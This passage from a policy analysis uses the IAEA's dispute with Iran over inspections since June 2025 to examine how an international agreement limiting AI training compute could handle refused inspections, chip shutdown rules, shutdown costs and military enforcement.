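| Replacement | An approved reserve inspector with the same skill | Reject the substitutes too, or withhold visas |
| Clarification | A specific question and a deadline | Answer late or vaguely |
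| Other evidence | Satellites, sensors, sales records or whistleblowers | Hide the activity or disconnect the sensors |
| Finding that nobody can verify compliance | A rule that makes the party responsible for providing enough evidence | Put pressure on staff, or outvote them |
| Referral to a governing body | Enough votes | Ask for more time, again and again |
| Loss of rights or benefits | Something the party values and others control | Do without it, or get it elsewhere |
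| Sanctions | Cooperation from the party's main trading partners | Use a veto, or trade through other countries |

Replacing an inspector helps only if the party objects to the person and not to the visit. For a site that is closed to inspectors, IAEA head Rafael Grossi described a sensible rule to The Washington Times (2025): the state must show why they can't have access, and in many cases it can offer alternatives.

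The most useful step for a compute agreement is a finding that the inspectorate cannot verify compliance, because this does not require proof that anyone cheated. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows the IAEA's Board to find that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing. A compute inspectorate could likewise report that it cannot account for a site's chip-hours, without accusing the operator of a secret training run.

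Referral can take a long time even when it is compulsory. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that the Board can evidently decide how long to wait. The Security Council then needs nine votes and no veto to impose anything.

Syria's loss of its OPCW vote was a modest penalty, and it may have made Syria less cooperative. A compute agreement could impose a larger one. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the coalition could withdraw either benefit from a member that refused inspections. This would work better against countries that need the infrastructure than against the United States or China, which would be providing it.

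Governments can design sanctions so that a veto cannot block them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint by one party would restore earlier UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and Britain used this procedure, and the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Russia and China opposed the sanctions' return but could not veto it, so they deny that the restored sanctions are valid.

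### Iran since June 2025

Iran previously objected to individual inspectors. Since June 2025 it has kept all inspectors out of its most important nuclear sites, and the IAEA has tried nearly all the responses in the table that it could use.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained signs of undeclared nuclear material at several places. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency cancelled the visit and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, says Iran expelled the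 inspectors, but Iran now stresses that the agency withdrew them.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused IAEA chief Grossi of having "directly facilitated" the bombing through a critical report in May, and said Grossi's wish to visit the bombed sites was possibly "malign in intent" (SpaceWar's *Iran says IAEA chief request to visit bombed sites suggests 'malign intent'* (2025)). A law suspending cooperation with the agency took effect on 2 July, and any further cooperation would depend on Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

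On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but they did not publish it. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran promised to report on the bombed facilities and their nuclear material as soon as possible, and the agency would give advance notice of visits to undamaged facilities.

The agency promptly announced visits to four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven inspections at undamaged facilities in Isfahan. Iran at first admitted inspectors to only one of the Tehran facilities, a research reactor. By mid-November it had opened all four, as well as the Bushehr power plant, and had agreed to visits at Isfahan. It had not opened any bombed site or delivered the promised report.

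On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Araghchi said the Board's resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Access had been improving, which supports his complaint, but it had not improved at the sites that mattered most.

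Iran and the agency then argued by letter. On 2 February 2026 Iran wrote that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Four days later the agency said commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. The agency also offered to examine the new enrichment plant's design in Tehran instead of at the plant, which would have avoided the danger of visiting the site.

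The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the agency once more stopped inspections. It returned to Bushehr in early June. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi said the memorandum gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). Iran accuses the United States of breaking the memorandum within weeks by resuming its attacks.

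On 9 September 2026, after delaying for 15 months, the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", because Russia and China can veto any Council action that follows (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)).

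Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month, but nowhere else. On 13 November the agency proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Two days later another deputy minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

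### The arguments on each side

On the day of the referral, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that international law lets a state suspend a treaty obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He also argued that Iran could not guarantee inspectors' safety, that the agency had stopped inspecting first, and that it had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of nuclear material.

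Iran also fears that inspections would help its attackers. Gharibabadi suggested that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Whatever the agency's motives, the United States and Israel could use a detailed report on a bombed plant to find out what they had missed.

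The agency replies that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Grossi said Iran's new law created obligations for Iran, not for the IAEA. The four Western governments behind the referral argued that the Board had repeatedly given Iran more time and got less cooperation in return. Iran had allowed no inspections in the three months before the vote (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

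Iran's case is strong for damaged tunnels during a war. It is much weaker for the undamaged sites it kept closed in autumn 2025, after the fighting had stopped, and for the overdue report, which Iran could write without letting inspectors in. Najafi's claim that Iran "has neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations is also hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025. Still, an honest government might hesitate to report where its uranium is if it expects the report to be used to bomb those locations.

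For this reason, Iran's refusal is poor evidence that it is building a weapon. A compliant state under attack might refuse nearly as often as a violator, as in the bottom row of the Bayesian table. The agency has not accused Iran of diverting material since the attacks, only said that it can't conclude that Iran has not.

### What the IAEA no longer knows

The IAEA relies on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record, from measurements, cameras and seals, of where nuclear material has been since the last check. It has lost that record for the material at the bombed sites.

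When the attacks began, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which it had verified 432.9 kilograms. If enriched further, the full 440.9 kilograms would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by December 2026 it had not checked this stockpile for nearly 18 months. The agency thinks more than 200 kilograms are still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

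Readmitting inspectors would not fully restore the agency's knowledge of Iran's program. If they found 400 of the 441 kilograms of enriched uranium, they might be unable to tell whether the bombs had scattered the rest or somebody had removed it, and the missing 41 kilograms would be nearly enough for one weapon. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost access to the workshops that make them in February 2021, and it does not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan is.

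Satellites have supplied some of the missing information. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged facility. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) criticizes the agency's written reports for giving governments less information about the uranium's location than Grossi has given journalists. An inspectorate that relies on outside evidence should give its members that evidence in writing, although in wartime this could help an attacker choose targets.

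A similar gap in inspections would do more damage at a data centre, because inspectors can weigh uranium when they return but can't measure past computation unless the records survive. In 18 months, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Acting on ambiguous findings

A compute inspectorate would often have to act without knowing whether a party had cheated. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a procedural violation, instead of presuming that an uncooperative party has broken the underlying rule.

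Treating a refusal of access as a procedural violation is usually fairer than treating it as illegal training. Inspectors can establish that an operator refused them access even if they can't establish what was inside. The agreement could set a limited consequence for the refusal, such as switching off the chips, and require more evidence before anyone imposed sanctions for illegal training.

That evidence could come from other verification methods. Suppose a refusal has raised the chance of a violation to 25 percent. If network sensors then show traffic that is three times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one, the chance rises to 50 percent. A credible whistleblower's report that is also three times as likely if there is a violation would raise it to 75 percent. But if the whistleblower had only seen the same sensor readings, inspectors would be counting the same evidence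 twice.

An agreement should specify in advance what happens at each level of confidence that the accused party is cheating. At 25 percent, more questions and closer monitoring would be reasonable. At 75 percent, one accused party in four would be innocent, which may be acceptable for a temporary shutdown but not for a military strike. Governments won't agree on exact probabilities, so the thresholds would have to be combinations of evidence, such as a refusal plus suspicious sensor readings.

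The MIRI draft allows 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it. These deadlines would at least prevent letters from going back and forth for months, as they did with Iran. But in five days the site with 10,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. It would pass the draft's prohibited level of 10²⁴ in just under three days, so an entire illegal run could finish before the answer was due.

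### Does switching off the chips remove the gain from delay?

Under the draft, chips must not run if the inspectorate can't get enough evidence about their use. If the operator switches them off as soon as it refuses entry, it gains no further computation by prolonging the dispute.

Outsiders could use a power meter outside the building to check fairly easily whether most of its chips had stopped, and no one would need to read any code. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts before cooling. If only 128 chips were running, they would draw about 90 kilowatts and might go unnoticed among the building's other equipment.

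The rule also makes the operator's behaviour easier to interpret. An operator that keeps its chips running after a shutdown order is openly breaking the agreement, whatever it was computing before, so governments could respond without having to guess whether its objection was sincere.

Switching off the chips works best for interrupting a training run at a known site. But a violator that has already finished its run can still gain from delay, because it has the model and can use the time to falsify records. Inspectors would still need protected logs to investigate what happened earlier. The rule is also useless against undeclared chips that nobody has found.

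A shutdown could be expensive for an honest party. At the prices used earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s would waste about $212,000 for each idle day, or $6.4 million a month, and losing customers could cost much more. An honest developer might give up a valid objection because it couldn't afford the shutdown. A violator that already has a finished model might willingly pay that much to keep inspectors away.

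A rival government could exploit this by requesting the draft's maximum of 20 challenge inspections a year, all at the same site. If each led to a three-day dispute over an unacceptable inspector, the site would be shut down for 60 days, wasting about $12.7 million and a sixth of the year's computing.

The chips should stay on if the operator rejects one inspector but promptly admits a qualified substitute. They could also stay on briefly if the operator accepted temporary sensors and sealed its logs. If only one of ten halls were under suspicion, switching off that hall would cost about $21,000 a day. If an independent panel upheld the operator's objection, the state that requested the inspection could compensate the operator, which would discourage frivolous requests.

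With these protections, honest parties would have an easy way to restart their chips, and violators would have to let an inspector in. A refusal that continued for a week despite the offer of three acceptable substitutes would be much stronger evidence of a violation than a refusal on the first morning.

Who has to agree also matters. If chips may run only while technical staff are satisfied, a deadlock between governments leaves the chips off. But if the Executive Council must vote to switch them off, its consensus rule lets the United States or China veto the decision and keep its own chips running. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement when a monitoring tool can also disable chips. This is a good safeguard against a hostile government abusing remote deactivation, but requiring the same approval before an operator must switch off its own chips would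 bring back the veto.

### Protective actions

If a government ignores the shutdown rule and sanctions fail, the MIRI draft's last resort is "protective actions", which can include military strikes.

Iran is the nearest precedent, and it is not encouraging for verification. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that shortly before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA confirmed that all of Iran's enrichment activities were still under safeguards. The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants, and the apparent lack of rebuilding suggests that they delayed the programme. But they also caused the IAEA to lose track of Iran's declared uranium stockpile, which inspectors could previously visit, and nobody outside Iran can now locate it with confidence.

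A strike on a data centre could destroy chips that take years to replace, so it might well stop a large training run. It would probably also destroy the logs that could show whether the run was illegal. If somebody had already copied the model's weights to another site, the model would survive.

The threat of strikes would also affect ordinary inspections. Because the United States and China would receive everything the inspectors learn, even a third-country host with nothing to hide would have the same reason as Iran to fear that an inspector's floor plan could be used to plan an attack. To reduce that fear, the inspectorate could keep exact layouts and the positions of cooling and power equipment on site, and give governments only its conclusions. A party that attacked an inspected site should also lose access to inspection data until the Executive Council had reviewed the attack. That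 review would need an exception to the council's consensus rule, because otherwise the attacker could veto the result.
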